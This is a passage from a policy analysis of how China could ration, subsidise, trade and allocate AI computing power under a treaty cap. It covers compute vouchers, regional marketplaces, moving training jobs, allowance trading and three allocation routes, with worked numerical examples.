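Today providers can respond to subsidised demand by installing more chips. Beijing, for example, planned to add 50,000 PFLOPS in the second half of 2026 (Deng 2026, *China, long seen as the world's factory*). A cap on chips would prevent this.

Suppose 100 chips are for rent at 10 yuan an hour each. Small companies rent 20 and large ones rent 80. For each yuan that their own cost rises, small companies want 2 fewer chips and large ones want 4 fewer. The city then starts to pay half of the small companies' bills. At the old price they would pay only 5 yuan and want 30 chips, so total demand would be 110. The price has to rise until demand is back to 100:

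- At 12 yuan, small companies pay 6 yuan and want 28 chips.
- Large companies pay the full 12 yuan and want 72.

Small companies gain 8 chips, and large ones lose 8. The chips' owners earn 1,200 yuan an hour instead of 1,000. The extra 200 yuan is more than the 168 yuan the city spends, because large companies pay the higher price too.

If the city subsidised everyone at the same rate, nobody would gain any chips. Users would bid until they were paying as much out of their own pockets as before:

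new price = old price ÷ (1 − subsidy rate)

If a voucher covers 50 percent of every user's bill, the price doubles to 20 yuan, each user still pays 10, and the whole subsidy goes to the owners of the computing power. A voucher can therefore move computing power to small users only if large users don't get one too. Shenzhen's scheme would be badly designed for this, since a large company can claim up to 10 million yuan.

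If chips are idle, however, a voucher could put them to use without raising the price much, and China has many half-empty local centres. Dong Yu, of Tsinghua University's development planning institute, proposes an extra subsidy for computing at night, according to Economic Daily's *算力涨价潮致中小企业用算难、用算贵 如何破解？* (2026). Under a cap on the number of chips, a night subsidy would probably be the best use of a money voucher, because those hours would otherwise go unused.

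The current schemes are too small to change the national price much. Shenzhen's and Shanghai's budgets together support about 3 billion yuan of rental a year, enough for roughly 1 percent of the national stock. Rents are rising despite the vouchers, which Dong blames on shortages of advanced chips and rising memory and energy costs. He thinks vouchers can only offset costs in the short term. Token prices can fall even while rents rise, because better software gets more tokens out of each chip. DeepSeek, for example, cut the price of its V4-Pro model to a quarter in the spring (Xinhua's *중국 AI 컴퓨팅 파워 '보편화' 급물살...2년 새 토큰 호출량 1천 배 폭발* (2026)).

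Under a cap, city vouchers would also let rich cities outbid poor ones. A hospital in Wuhan could lose its chips to a start-up in Shenzhen because Shenzhen had the larger budget. The NDRC might restrict such schemes, as it did with provincial electricity discounts.

### Vouchers for hours

A money voucher buys less compute as the price rises. If a cap pushed the price from 12 to 30 yuan per H100-hour, Shenzhen's 500 million yuan would support 33 million hours instead of 83 million. If the NDRC held the price at 12 yuan in a pool run by the state telecom operators, a money voucher would only add people to the queue.

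Officials could instead issue vouchers for hours of chip time. They would set aside a pool of chips, then issue no more hours than it could supply. A company that now gets 1 million yuan toward a 2-million-yuan bill might get the right to 167,000 H100-hours at 12 yuan each. The provider would subtract the hours as the company used them. Shenzhen already requires providers to log use, and a system like E-Town's could deduct hours as easily as yuan.

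Each voucher would need several other terms:

- **Chip type.** Officials could issue more hours for slower chips such as Huawei's 910C, but those hours would use up more of the pool.
- **Dates and group size.** The voucher would have to fix both, because 167,000 hours are of little use for training if the provider offers 19 chips one day and none the next.
- **Expiry.** Beijing's money vouchers last at most a year. Hours would have to expire sooner, perhaps after three months, so that others could use what the holder did not need.

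If the market rate were 30 yuan an hour, renting out 83 million hours a year at 12 yuan would cost the providers about 1.5 billion yuan in lost rent, three times Shenzhen's present budget. The city could compensate them, or the NDRC could make the low price a condition of their allowances.

Officials would also have to choose among applicants when there were too few hours for everyone. Beijing serves applicants in the order they apply, which favours those who follow official websites closely. Jiangsu ranks them by score, which lets officials prioritise useful projects but also gives them more room to favour friends. A lottery among qualified small companies would be the hardest to manipulate.

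### Who has benefited

Reports of individual awards are easy to find, but the cities rarely publish how much of their voucher budgets they have spent. In Nantong, Jiangsu, an IT company rented a year of computing from China Mobile for 504,000 yuan. The company paid half, and the city and district paid the rest. Other small companies told Economic Daily that they had heard of vouchers but did not know how to apply or how much they would save.

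A June 2026 article on the trade site 钛媒体 claimed that the subsidies go to big companies and that small teams are not eligible to apply. Shenzhen's rules partly support this claim. The minimum bill excludes many small users, and the 2025 guide required the qualifications of a project leader and two other main members, more people than a one-person company has. The city used to favour smaller firms. In its 2024 round, 深圳市科技创新局 set a limit of 3 million yuan a year for small and medium-sized companies and 2 million for larger ones. The later limit of 10 million applies to companies of all sizes.

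Some governments are now trying to reach smaller users. Wuhan's and Jiangsu's schemes accept one-person companies. In October 2026 Shanghai said it would let providers apply on behalf of many customers at once and extend its vouchers to more small firms (钛媒体).

The largest developers gain little from vouchers. A company that claimed Shenzhen's maximum would have a bill of 20 million yuan, enough to rent about 190 H100-equivalents for a year. With that many chips, it would need two years to do as much computing as DeepSeek-R1 took. The Foreign Policy Research Institute likewise finds that vouchers suit smaller, specialised models, while China's leading companies dominate access to the best clusters.

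There is little public evidence on fraud, but the rules show what officials fear. Jiangxi province's rules, in force since August 2026, let officials recover money from applicants who fake results or claim twice, and cancel payments when providers supply false evidence (江西省发展改革委 (2026)). A provider could still collude with an unrelated customer by billing 2 million yuan for 1 million yuan of computing, collecting 1 million from the city and quietly returning part of the customer's payment. Auditors would catch this if they compared the usage logs with the invoice. Vouchers for a set number of computing hours would remove the reason to inflate prices, but companies would still have a reason to overstate the hours used.

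Shenzhen's threshold also encourages waste that the rules allow. A company that needs 400,000 yuan of computing gets no subsidy, but if it rents 500,000 yuan's worth, it pays only 250,000. Any company with a bill between 250,000 and 500,000 yuan can save money by renting computing it doesn't need. Under a cap, those hours would be unavailable to other users. Officials could avoid the problem by subsidising only the part of the bill above the threshold.

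Subsidies from different levels of government can also add up. Shenzhen's Longgang district pays up to 30 percent of a company's computing bill, capped at 6 million yuan (Longgang's measures). The city rejects applicants that have already received more than half the contract's value from other public funds. Unless officials count the two subsidies together, the rule as written seems to let a company collect 30 percent from Longgang and 50 percent from the city, leaving it to pay 400,000 yuan of a 2-million-yuan bill.

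No city seems to have published a study of whether voucher holders did more than they would have done without the money. Jiangxi requires yearly performance reviews, but these could easily measure only the money spent and the companies served, so a company that would have rented the same chips anyway would count as a success.

Jiangsu could make better use of the data from its model vouchers. Companies just above the score at which the money runs out should be much like those just below it, so any later difference in their research spending or products is probably due to the subsidy. Comparing the two groups would cost very little, since the province already has the scores. For vouchers for computing hours, officials could compare the winners and losers of a lottery in the same way.

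## Trading and moving computing power between regions

A start-up in Shanghai with a compute voucher may find that the nearest available chips are in Guizhou, 1,500 kilometres away. China has built several marketplaces to connect buyers and sellers of computing power, all of which sell time on chips that stay where they are. Under a cap, officials would also have to decide whether holders could sell their allowances, which would give buyers the right to have their own chips.

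### The marketplaces

The largest catalogue is the marketplace on MIIT's China Computing Platform, which CAICT has been building with industry since 2017. In July 2025 it had just over 1,000 registered companies and 100 providers, as Zhu reported. By September 2026 it had more than 10,000 companies, over 200 providers and more than 2,000 computing products, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site. These figures don't measure sales. The Paper lists unified scheduling across regions among the platform's next steps, so the platform probably can't yet move jobs between sellers automatically.

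The National Data Administration has a second platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen for monitoring and scheduling computing power. Eastmoney's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026) reports that more than 20 scheduling operators joined the platform in August. It was monitoring 1,450 EFLOPS at the time, about two thirds of the national total in June.

Local marketplaces are older. One opened in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, in February 2023 with 27 companies and institutions (Liao's *China Debuts First Computing Power Trading Hub* (2023)). Shanghai's internet exchange centre runs a trading platform in the Lingang district, according to the financial site Futu. The city also has a municipal platform, which managed nearly 20 of Shanghai's 120 EFLOPS in January (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026)). Guizhou's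 node of the national network had attracted 48 service providers by the start of 2026, according to China Daily.

Hangzhou publishes the most about actual use. A local company, Zhejiang Computing Power Technology, opened the city's platform in March 2025. *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026), a People's Daily feature, says the platform has connected more than 13 EFLOPS and over 20 types of chip, and has served about 130 small and medium-sized customers. Its users consume around 50 billion tokens a day, up from a few billion when the platform added a service offering many companies' models. That is under 0.04 percent of the 140 trillion tokens China used daily in March. If a model with half a trillion parameters processed all 50 billion, it would need about 1,900 H100s running at a third of their rated speed, or perhaps a seventh of the platform's capacity.

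A seller can list the same chips on a national platform, a city platform and its own website, so adding up the chips connected to each platform would count some more than once. This double counting does little harm while the platforms only sell hours of computing, as long as a seller doesn't rent out the same hour twice.

### What is for sale, and at what price

The sellers offer four main products. A customer can rent racks and install its own chips, rent a whole server by the "machine-hour" (机时), rent single chips by the "card-hour" (卡时), or buy tokens from a model somebody else runs. Under a cap, a customer who rented only racks would need its own allowance for the chips it installed. The other three products would use the seller's allowance.

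Most prices come from sellers' price lists or private negotiation. In Hangzhou they depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract, and the operator says its costs are 10 to 15 percent below the market's. MIIT's 2025 interconnection plan still listed rules for measuring, pricing and trading computing power among those that officials had to write.

Public reference prices for computing power are new. In June, Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of SMM GPU Cloud Compute Spot Price Index* (2026) announced an index of rental prices. The same month, Shanghai's government said it would prepare computing power futures, which are contracts that fix a price today for a later date (Yicai's *Shanghai to Launch New Electricity, Computing Power Futures*). The government gave no timeline, according to the South China Morning Post. An AI developer could use futures to protect itself against rising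 rents. But if little computing time is rented on the open market, a large owner could push the index up by holding some back, and a cap would make that easier.

### The plan to sell idle capacity

The state-run cloud that MIIT was planning with the telecom operators in 2025 would go further than these marketplaces by scheduling the jobs itself. Chen Yili, a deputy chief engineer at CAICT, said that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" and that users would only have to state how much computing and network capacity they needed, without worrying about which chips were used (Reuters, 2025).

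The plan would matter more under a cap on the number of chips held than it does now. If the chips in a group of local centres are busy 30 percent of the time and a marketplace raises that to 40 percent, the centres do a third more work with no new chips, and a treaty partner that counted only chips would not see the increase.

But many chips sit idle for reasons that a marketplace can't fix. Li Huan, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, told the People's Daily that some places have built computing centres without steady customers, network connections or specialist staff.

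### One job, from Shanghai to Guizhou

Suppose a Shanghai company makes crop-monitoring software and wants to train a model on 100 terabytes of satellite images. It needs 500 H100-equivalents for two weeks, or 168,000 chip-hours. At 12 yuan per chip-hour, the bill is about 2 million yuan.

**Matching.** The company searches a platform by chip type, number, dates and price, finds a centre in Guizhou and signs a contract. The Hangzhou operator says it once found capacity within a day for a film-effects start-up after big vendors had quoted two to three weeks. This is the operator's own success story, so most orders probably take longer.

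**Moving the data.** Sending 100 terabytes over a leased line of one gigabit per second takes more than nine days. At the price that Hanso gives, 160,000 yuan a month, the line adds 8 percent to the bill. Much faster transfers are possible on CENI, a state-built research network. In a test, 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou reached a university in Hubei, about 1,000 kilometres away, in 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second, according to China Daily's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025). But CENI is a testbed, so the company would more likely rent a line or send hard disks by courier.

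**Converting the software.** The company's code should run with few changes if the Guizhou centre has Nvidia chips. If it has Ascends, engineers have to adapt the code and run a short test to check that the model learns as well as before. The Hangzhou operator says that technical adaptation and supplier negotiations used to take companies several months. Chen's promise that customers can ignore the chips is realistic for those who buy tokens, because the seller has already converted the software, but much less realistic for a company that brings its own training code.

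The centre starts the job and regularly saves the partly trained model, so that a broken server wipes out hours of work instead of days. Even a model with 100 billion parameters takes up only about 200 gigabytes, so the leased line can send it back in under half an hour.

**Settlement.** The data centre reports the chip-hours used, the platform multiplies them by the price, and the customer pays the total minus any voucher. The platform may keep a commission, which the broker GF Securities lists as one source of income for such businesses. The customer and the data centre could still disagree over who pays for hours lost to a crash. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling product, says in People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) that practice will have to settle how regions should share the gains and whether the network needs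 a single scheduling authority.

### Which jobs move well

The cost of moving a job depends on how much data it needs for each hour of computing. Sending a terabyte over the leased line takes 2.2 hours and costs about 490 yuan if the line is always full, the same as renting a chip for 41 hours. Cheap western electricity saves little by comparison. An H100 and its share of the server use about 1.3 kilowatt-hours per hour, so if power costs 0.35 yuan less per kilowatt-hour in the west, the move saves about 0.45 yuan on an hour's rental of 12 yuan. A job would have to use nearly 1,100 chip-hours per terabyte for the electricity savings to cover the cost of moving its data. Under a cap, companies would send jobs west mainly because chips were available there.

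Network delay rules out fewer jobs than people often assume. Light in a fibre covers 1,000 kilometres in about 5 milliseconds, so a round trip over that distance takes at least 10. The East Data, West Computing programme aimed for a delay of at most 20 milliseconds by 2025, but a project manager quoted by Reuters said many western centres missed that target. Guizhou now advertises 10 milliseconds to the cities around Guangzhou and 20 to Beijing and the Yangtze delta (People's Daily, 2026). Delays of this length are too long for some financial trading, but a chatbot user would not notice them.

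| Job | Data to move | Tolerates delay? | Moves well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a text model at one western site | A few terabytes | Yes | Yes |
| Film rendering | Often large | Yes | Usually |
| Chatbots | Tiny | Mostly | Yes |
| Training on video or satellite images | Very large | Yes | Only with fast lines or posted disks |
| Remote surgery, high-speed trading | Small | No | No |
| One training run split across distant sites | Constant exchange | No | Poorly |

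The fibre links between east and west could become a bottleneck. Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) reports that they are struggling to keep pace with new data centres. The cables China Telecom is laying beside high-speed railways have 16 times the capacity of the previous generation.

Operators still move very little computing work between regions at short notice. In July 2026 Shanghai's grid company asked 16 data centres to cut their power use during the summer peak, and together they cut it by up to 97.8 megawatts. Wang and Li (2026) count 13 cases in which a centre adjusted equipment such as cooling and batteries, three in which it switched to diesel generators, and only one in which it sent computing work to another region.

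### Splitting one training run

A developer that can't find enough free chips in one place might try to split a run between hubs, though the links are too slow for ordinary training. There are three usual ways to divide a training run among chips, and they need very different amounts of communication:

- **Tensor parallelism** divides each layer of the model among several chips, which have to exchange results constantly. It works only inside one data centre.
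- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different data. The groups combine their updates after every round.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group some of the model's layers. A group passes its intermediate results to the next one, which usually means sending much less data.

Combining the updates is slow over long distances. For a model with 100 billion parameters, one set of updates at two bytes per parameter is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send at the speed of the CENI telescope test. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) cites an earlier study in which pipeline parallelism trained models across regions faster than data parallelism did.

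When a pipeline spans several cities, chips stand idle while they wait for results to arrive. *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce this idle time by starting more work early. In tests on 64 Ascend 910B chips in three data centres, joined by 120-kilometre links with a total capacity of 3.2 terabits per second, its schedule cut the share of idle time by up to 79 percent and made each round of training about 9 percent faster than the standard schedule did on the same chips. These results don't show how far the three sites fell short of a single one. The test was also small. If traffic grew in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 10,000 would need 500 terabits per second, or 1,250 of the 400-gigabit channels that China Unicom uses between hubs. The real need may be lower, because Dai and colleagues found that training could get by with less than the full bandwidth.

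CENI's director, Liu Yunjie, made the strongest claim, that the linked centres reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single one (Gizmodo (2025)). He also said that training a model with 100 billion parameters across regions takes more than 500,000 rounds of about 16 seconds each, or roughly three months. Both figures are hard to judge without the number of chips and the speed of the links. Sending full sets of updates at the speed of the telescope test would have taken up the 16 seconds by itself, so the centres must have used faster links or sent far less data.

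Reinforcement learning is easier to split between data centres. A model makes many attempts at a task, and a trainer adjusts it according to the results. The attempts can run in a second data centre, which needs only a fresh copy of the model after each adjustment. In *TensorHub* (2026), researchers split training this way using Nvidia chips. A full training step took 68 seconds when every chip in the second centre fetched its own copy, and 60 seconds when one group of chips fetched the copy and shared it with its neighbours.

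Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on the results, now makes up a large part of developing a model. A company could rent scattered chips, including H20s with their fast memory, for the attempts and keep its best cluster for the adjustments. Inspectors enforcing a cap could then miss much of the computing that went into the model if they looked only for large clusters.

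### Hours and allowances

These marketplaces sell only services. When a centre in Gansu rents 1,000 chips to a Shanghai company for a year, it sells 8.76 million chip-hours and keeps the chips. If it sold 1,000 allowances instead, it would have to scrap those chips or ship them out, and the Shanghai company could install 1,000 of its own.

| | Selling hours | Selling an allowance |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets | Use of the seller's chips for a set time | The right to hold or use capacity under the cap |
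| Where the chips are | With the seller | Wherever the buyer installs them |
| Seller's limit afterwards | Unchanged | Lower |
| Exists in China now | Yes | No |

China has no market in computing allowances because it has no cap on computing power. But its companies already trade carbon allowances, and its aluminium producers buy the right to build smelters. To set up a similar market for chips, officials would have to add several things.

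**A register of titles.** MIIT's codes describe capacity that a supplier offers to customers, but they give the supplier no right to hold it. A title register would record who owned each allowance, how many H100-equivalents it covered, when it expired and whether the owner had pledged it as collateral. A sale would take effect only when the register recorded it, so nobody could sell the same allowance twice. If the buyer installed chips before the seller removed its own, the country could exceed the treaty cap for several weeks, so an allowance should pass to the buyer only after somebody has checked that the seller's chips are gone.

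**Limits on hoarding.** A rich company might buy allowances it didn't need in order to keep them from competitors. The carbon market limits how many unused allowances a company can carry over, but this wouldn't work for a chip allowance that lasts as long as the cap does. Officials could limit the share that any one corporate group may hold. They could also make hoarding expensive by charging a yearly fee per allowance. A fee would be easier to run than a rule that takes back idle allowances, because owners could get around that rule by running pointless jobs.

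If a company in Gansu sold computing power to one in Shanghai, officials would have to decide whether to lower Gansu's total and raise Shanghai's. If totals moved with each sale, Gansu's government could lose a data centre it had helped to pay for, and would want a veto over such sales. If all 31 provincial governments had vetoes, there would hardly be a national market, but without them the provincial totals would mean little after the first year of trading.

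The computing market is also separate from the markets for electricity and carbon. In Caixin's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China's AI Edge* (2026), Hu Rong, who runs a grid company's research institute, called for joining all three. A data centre that bought chip allowances would still need to arrange its power separately, and might get one without the other.

### How trade could undo the division

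Suppose Beijing gave Gansu 5 percent of a stock of 2.6 million H100-equivalents, or 130,000, and local users needed only 20,000. If Gansu could sell the rest, ByteDance and Alibaba would probably buy most of it. Economists would mostly welcome this. When permits trade with few restrictions and low transaction costs, they go to whoever will pay most, almost regardless of who received them first. The initial allocation mainly determines who gets the money from the sales.

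Whether that is a failure depends on what the planners wanted. If they gave Gansu a large share to help a poor province, cash might help just as much. If they wanted data centres near western wind farms, selling allowances could defeat that aim, but selling hours would not, because the chips would stay in Gansu. If they wanted hospitals and small factories to use the chips, either kind of sale could defeat that aim.

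A ban on selling allowances would not be enough, because a university with a reserved allowance could lease all its hours to Moonshot for ten years, which would have much the same effect as a sale. Officials would also have to limit how long leases could last and what share of reserved capacity the holder could rent out. For example, they might let a laboratory rent out a fifth of its hours for no more than three months at a time. With these limits, some reserved chips would sit idle while companies waited to use them.

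Beijing would probably let people trade computing hours fairly freely at first but approve transfers of allowances one by one. Provinces already make similar deals with each other. In June 2026 Chongqing published a plan to bring in computing power from Xinjiang, with companies helping to build a shared base there on market terms. The city aims to have 100 EFLOPS available for scheduling by 2027. Under a cap, two governments could add allowances to such a contract, much as provinces can already sell each other energy quota. Officials could then see what each side was giving up, but a small company with spare allowances would have no easy way to find a buyer.

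Trade could also send computing power abroad. Xinhua reports that Chinese companies have begun selling tokens to overseas users as an export service, and that more foreign developers are training models in China. A treaty could exclude chips rented by foreigners from China's total, as it could for chips in Malaysia. Tokens are harder to exclude because the foreign customer never rents a chip, and one cluster may serve Chinese and foreign users at the same time. If tokens counted against the country where the chips were, each token sold abroad would use up some of China's allowance, and officials might have to ration exports when Chinese companies were short of computing power.

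## One allowance divided in three ways

Suppose a treaty took effect at the end of June 2026 and let China hold 1,500 EFLOPS of AI computing power. The register showed 2,185, so Chinese holders would have to give up 685 EFLOPS, or 31 percent. That is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei made in 2025. By the end of September the stock had reached 2,592 EFLOPS, and the same cap would have required a 42 percent cut.

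No official source breaks the national total down by type of holder, so the shares in the table are illustrative. The operators' figure is close to what they report. Large private firms get just over half because they bought some domestic chips and most of the Nvidia chips, which make up about half the stock by Zakaria's estimate. The other rows are guesses.

| Holder | Capacity, EFLOPS | Share | Chips in use | Capacity in use, EFLOPS |
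|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large private firms | 1,200 | 55% | 80% | 960 |
| Start-ups | 150 | 7% | 90% | 135 |
| State telecom operators | 230 | 11% | 90% | 207 |
| Local centres | 485 | 22% | 40% | 194 |
| Laboratories and government | 120 | 5% | 50% | 60 |
| Total | 2,185 | 100% | 71% | 1,556 |

The use rates are also assumptions, chosen so that their average is close to the official rate. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives that rate as 71.4 percent for all computing facilities, including those not used for AI.

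### Provincial quotas

On the first route, the NDRC gives each province an allowance, which the province then divides. If the NDRC did as it usually does with energy targets, it would ask nearly every province for the same percentage cut, and the provinces would fight over the starting point. The Jiangsu provincial government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) puts the province's AI capacity at 65.5 EFLOPS at the end of 2025. Hohhot, a single city in Inner Mongolia, has about 120 EFLOPS by 廉's figures. An equal percentage cut would leave Hohhot with 82 EFLOPS and Jiangsu with 45, although Jiangsu has more than twenty times as many people. Dividing by population would give Jiangsu about 90.

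Inside each province, officials would probably go easier on the centres and laboratories they had paid for. Suppose they cut these at half the rate x that they apply to everyone else. Private firms, start-ups and operators hold 1,580 EFLOPS, and the favoured group holds 605:

1,580 × x + 605 × x ÷ 2 = 685, so x = 36.4 percent

Large private firms would keep 763 of their 1,200 EFLOPS, while local centres would keep 397 of their 485. The half-empty local centres would keep a larger share than the companies that use their chips most.

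### Allowances issued directly to firms

Under grandfathering, Beijing multiplies every holder's registered stock by 1,500 ÷ 2,185, or 0.686. Large private firms keep 824 EFLOPS and local centres 333.

A benchmark would instead reward use. Since the total is fixed, each holder gets a share of the cap equal to its share of the capacity in use:

allowance = 1,500 × holder's capacity in use ÷ 1,556

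Large private firms now get 1,500 × 960 ÷ 1,556, or 925 EFLOPS. Local centres fall to 187, a loss of 61 percent.

This result depends heavily on the local centres' reported use. Suppose cities rent idle chips to companies they own, raising that figure from 40 to 80 percent without any more real work. Total reported use becomes 1,750 EFLOPS, and the centres' allowance rises by 146 to 333 EFLOPS, the same as under grandfathering. Large private firms lose 102 EFLOPS of that increase, the operators 23, start-ups 14, and laboratories and government 7.

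Hourly readings from the chips would expose empty rentals, but they would also penalise honest customers. Fang Lei, chairman of the AI cloud company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that most customers, apart from developers of foundation models, can rarely use more than 20 percent of their chips' capacity in a single line of business. A factory with 100 chips at 20 percent use would get allowances for only 19, and would have to share chips with others that are busy at different hours.

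### A state set-aside, with the rest for sale

On the third route, Beijing first reserves 150 EFLOPS, a tenth of the cap, for laboratories and government. Suppose it then gives a third of the remaining 1,350 to the telecom operators to rent out, and auctions the other 900 through exchanges. If large firms buy 80 percent of the auctioned capacity, and start-ups and local centres buy 10 percent each, the large firms get 720 EFLOPS and the other two groups get 90 each.

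The operators would have allowances for 450 EFLOPS but chips for only 230. Buying the other 220 would cost about 47 billion yuan at the price Scher and colleagues use. The operators could probably afford that, since *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (Li, 2026) reports that China Mobile alone plans to spend more than 100 billion yuan on AI computing in 2027. There would be plenty of sellers, because large private firms would have 480 EFLOPS to get rid of.

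Those firms would also have to pay for permission to keep using chips they already owned. If an allowance cost a tenth as much as a chip, allowances for their 720 EFLOPS would cost about 15 billion yuan. Start-ups could get back to their present 150 EFLOPS by renting 60 from the operators, but only if they reached the front of the queue.

| Holder | Before | Provincial quotas | Grandfathering | Benchmark | Set-aside and sale |
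|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large private firms | 1,200 | 763 | 824 | 925 | 720 |
| Start-ups | 150 | 95 | 103 | 130 | 90 |
| State telecom operators | 230 | 146 | 158 | 200 | 450 |
| Local centres | 485 | 397 | 333 | 187 | 90 |
| Laboratories and government | 120 | 98 | 82 | 58 | 150 |

(All figures are in EFLOPS. Each route adds up to 1,500, apart from rounding.)

Each group would lobby for the route under which it does best: private firms of both sizes for a benchmark, local centres for provincial quotas, and the operators and laboratories for the set-aside. No group does best or worst under grandfathering, which would make it the easiest to agree on.

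A 31 percent cut in chips need not mean 31 percent less computing. If the remaining 1,500 EFLOPS ran at 90 percent, 1,350 would be in use, only 13 percent less than before. In the feature *织就算力一张网*, an executive at the company running the supercomputing network's Zhengzhou hub claims that pooled scheduling has raised use across the network from under 50 percent to full load. Officials should count on much less than 90 percent nationwide, since many chips are in the wrong place or hard to program. But any route that moved allowances from idle centres to busy users would reduce the loss of computing.

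### How the routes compare

| Criterion | Provincial quotas | Grandfathering | Benchmark | Set-aside and sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months of bargaining | Fastest | Slow, needs data on use | Slowest, needs auctions and new rules |
| Fit with an absolute cap | Good on paper, but provinces miss targets | Exact | Exact only if officials scale claims down | Exact |
| Private developers | Depend on the host province | Same cut as everyone | Best for busy firms | Must pay, and may lose to richer rivals |
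| Evasion | Lending racks to a neighbour | Inflating the baseline | Faking use | Hoarding, reselling cheap rentals |
| Outside checking | Hard, 31 moving totals | Easiest, a list of holders and chips | Hard, inspectors must see use | Easy at big campuses, hard for a secret reserve |

The last row matters most to a treaty partner. Inspectors can check a grandfathered allowance by comparing a company's chips with a number on a list. Under provincial quotas, they would have to check chips that can cross a provincial border overnight. A benchmark makes it no harder to check the national total, which is the partner's main concern, but the partner would struggle to tell whether a company had earned its share.

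Speed matters more to Beijing because the stock grows by more than 100 EFLOPS a month. If Beijing spent a year designing auctions, China would add more chips in that time than the entire cut in the example.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that governments can use computing power to decide who builds AI, because they can count chips and deny people access to them. They also warn that this could concentrate power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing out of the controls. None of these measures captures that risk, which is greatest under the third route because a few state companies would decide who could rent a chip.

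### Which route officials tend to choose

Refrigerants are the nearest precedent, because a treaty also limits China's total. The Montreal Protocol and its Kigali Amendment restrict gases that damage the ozone layer or warm the climate. The Chinese government's *中国履行《关于消耗臭氧层物质的蒙特利尔议定书》国家方案（2025—2030年）* turns the limits into yearly production quotas for individual companies. Companies that use 100 tonnes or more of HCFCs (an older type of refrigerant) a year also need a quota, while smaller users only need to register. Producers may sell only to quota holders and registered companies, except when they export. The plan for 2025 was to cut HCFC production by 67.5 percent from the base period. That is a much deeper cut than the one in the example, but China had more than a decade to make it.

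The environment ministry adjusts the quotas every year. For 2026 it cut HCFC production by 7 percent to 151,411 tonnes, according to CHEAA, the appliance industry's association. It raised the quota for HFCs, the newer gases, by just under 1 percent to ease a shortage that had pushed up prices. It could do this because China's treaty limit for HFCs is generous. The Environmental Investigation Agency complains in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* that the limit lets emissions keep growing. Officials could not relieve a shortage of computing power this way under a cap set 31 percent below the stock.

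Outsiders can also check refrigerants by measuring the gases in the air, a method that would not work for undeclared chips. Scientists used such measurements to estimate that China's emissions of three HFCs in 2022 were equivalent to 206 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

China applies a stricter form of direct quotas to rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. *China's Governance of Rare Earths and Its Global Implications*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes how MIIT, the NDRC and the natural resources ministry set yearly totals, name the companies that may mine and refine, and bar all others. By the 10th of each month, firms must report where their products went. Only two state-owned groups could get quotas in 2024, down from six in earlier years, according to Mining Technology (2025). Companies that relied on imported ore resisted a proposal to bring it under the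 quotas, and developers renting chips abroad might resist a similar rule. RSIS finds that illegal mining continues even with so few legal producers.

Beijing limits energy use through the provinces but gives refrigerant and rare earth quotas directly to companies. The number of holders seems to explain the difference, since millions of homes and factories consume energy. A few dozen companies hold most AI chips, so Beijing would more likely give them allowances directly. The refrigerant and rare earth quotas limit new production, though, and neither required officials to take existing equipment from its owners.

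Relations between Beijing and the provinces support the same conclusion. The NDRC lacked the data to fine-tune its provincial energy targets, and planners have since been taking back control over where data centres are built. Schaefer writes in DigiChina's collection that state companies and agencies have kept their own small data centres, which compete with the big clouds for the same scarce chips. The five-year plan calls for them to move to public clouds such as Alibaba's and Huawei's. Letting provinces divide the chips would undo much of this.

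The most recent rationing of foreign chips also went company by company. Liu reported in September 2026 that Beijing might let some firms buy a new Nvidia workstation chip, the RTX Pro 5500 (*China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*). MIIT asked ByteDance and Alibaba how many they wanted and what for, according to the Korean news site iNews24. ByteDance was considering about a million, two quarters' worth of the supply Nvidia planned for China. The sale also depended on American export rules. Officials asked for applications instead of applying a formula, and they would presumably want to keep some of that discretion under a cap.

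Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who also contributed to the DigiChina collection, writes that Beijing tends to let companies move ahead and then intervene quickly once a danger becomes visible. If it did the same with chips, it might leave existing holders mostly alone at first, then tighten the rules abruptly after a public violation.

### Market forces and the state

In June 2026 NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would be decisive "in the concrete building process" (在具体建设过程中) of the national computing network, according to the fuller Chinese text in People's Daily. His statement is about who builds and pays for data centres. It does not cover who gets chips when there are too few. China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026) reported more broadly that market forces would play a decisive role in developing the network, which could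 appear to include dividing up the chips.

Li also promised to strengthen monitoring and "market-based scheduling" of computing power, but admitted that the technology and mechanisms for both still needed a breakthrough. The scheduling promise suggests that the NDRC wants customers to buy computing time at market prices. Officials could still decide who may hold the chips, just as the state can limit how many days a coal mine works while letting it sell at a market price.

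At another briefing in July, the NDRC cited an estimate of about 4 trillion yuan in new direct investment in the computing network by 2030. It said that enterprises would provide most of the money and that private investors would have more room to invest, according to Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026). But "enterprises" in official Chinese usage includes state-owned ones, so a network built mostly by China Mobile would fit that description.

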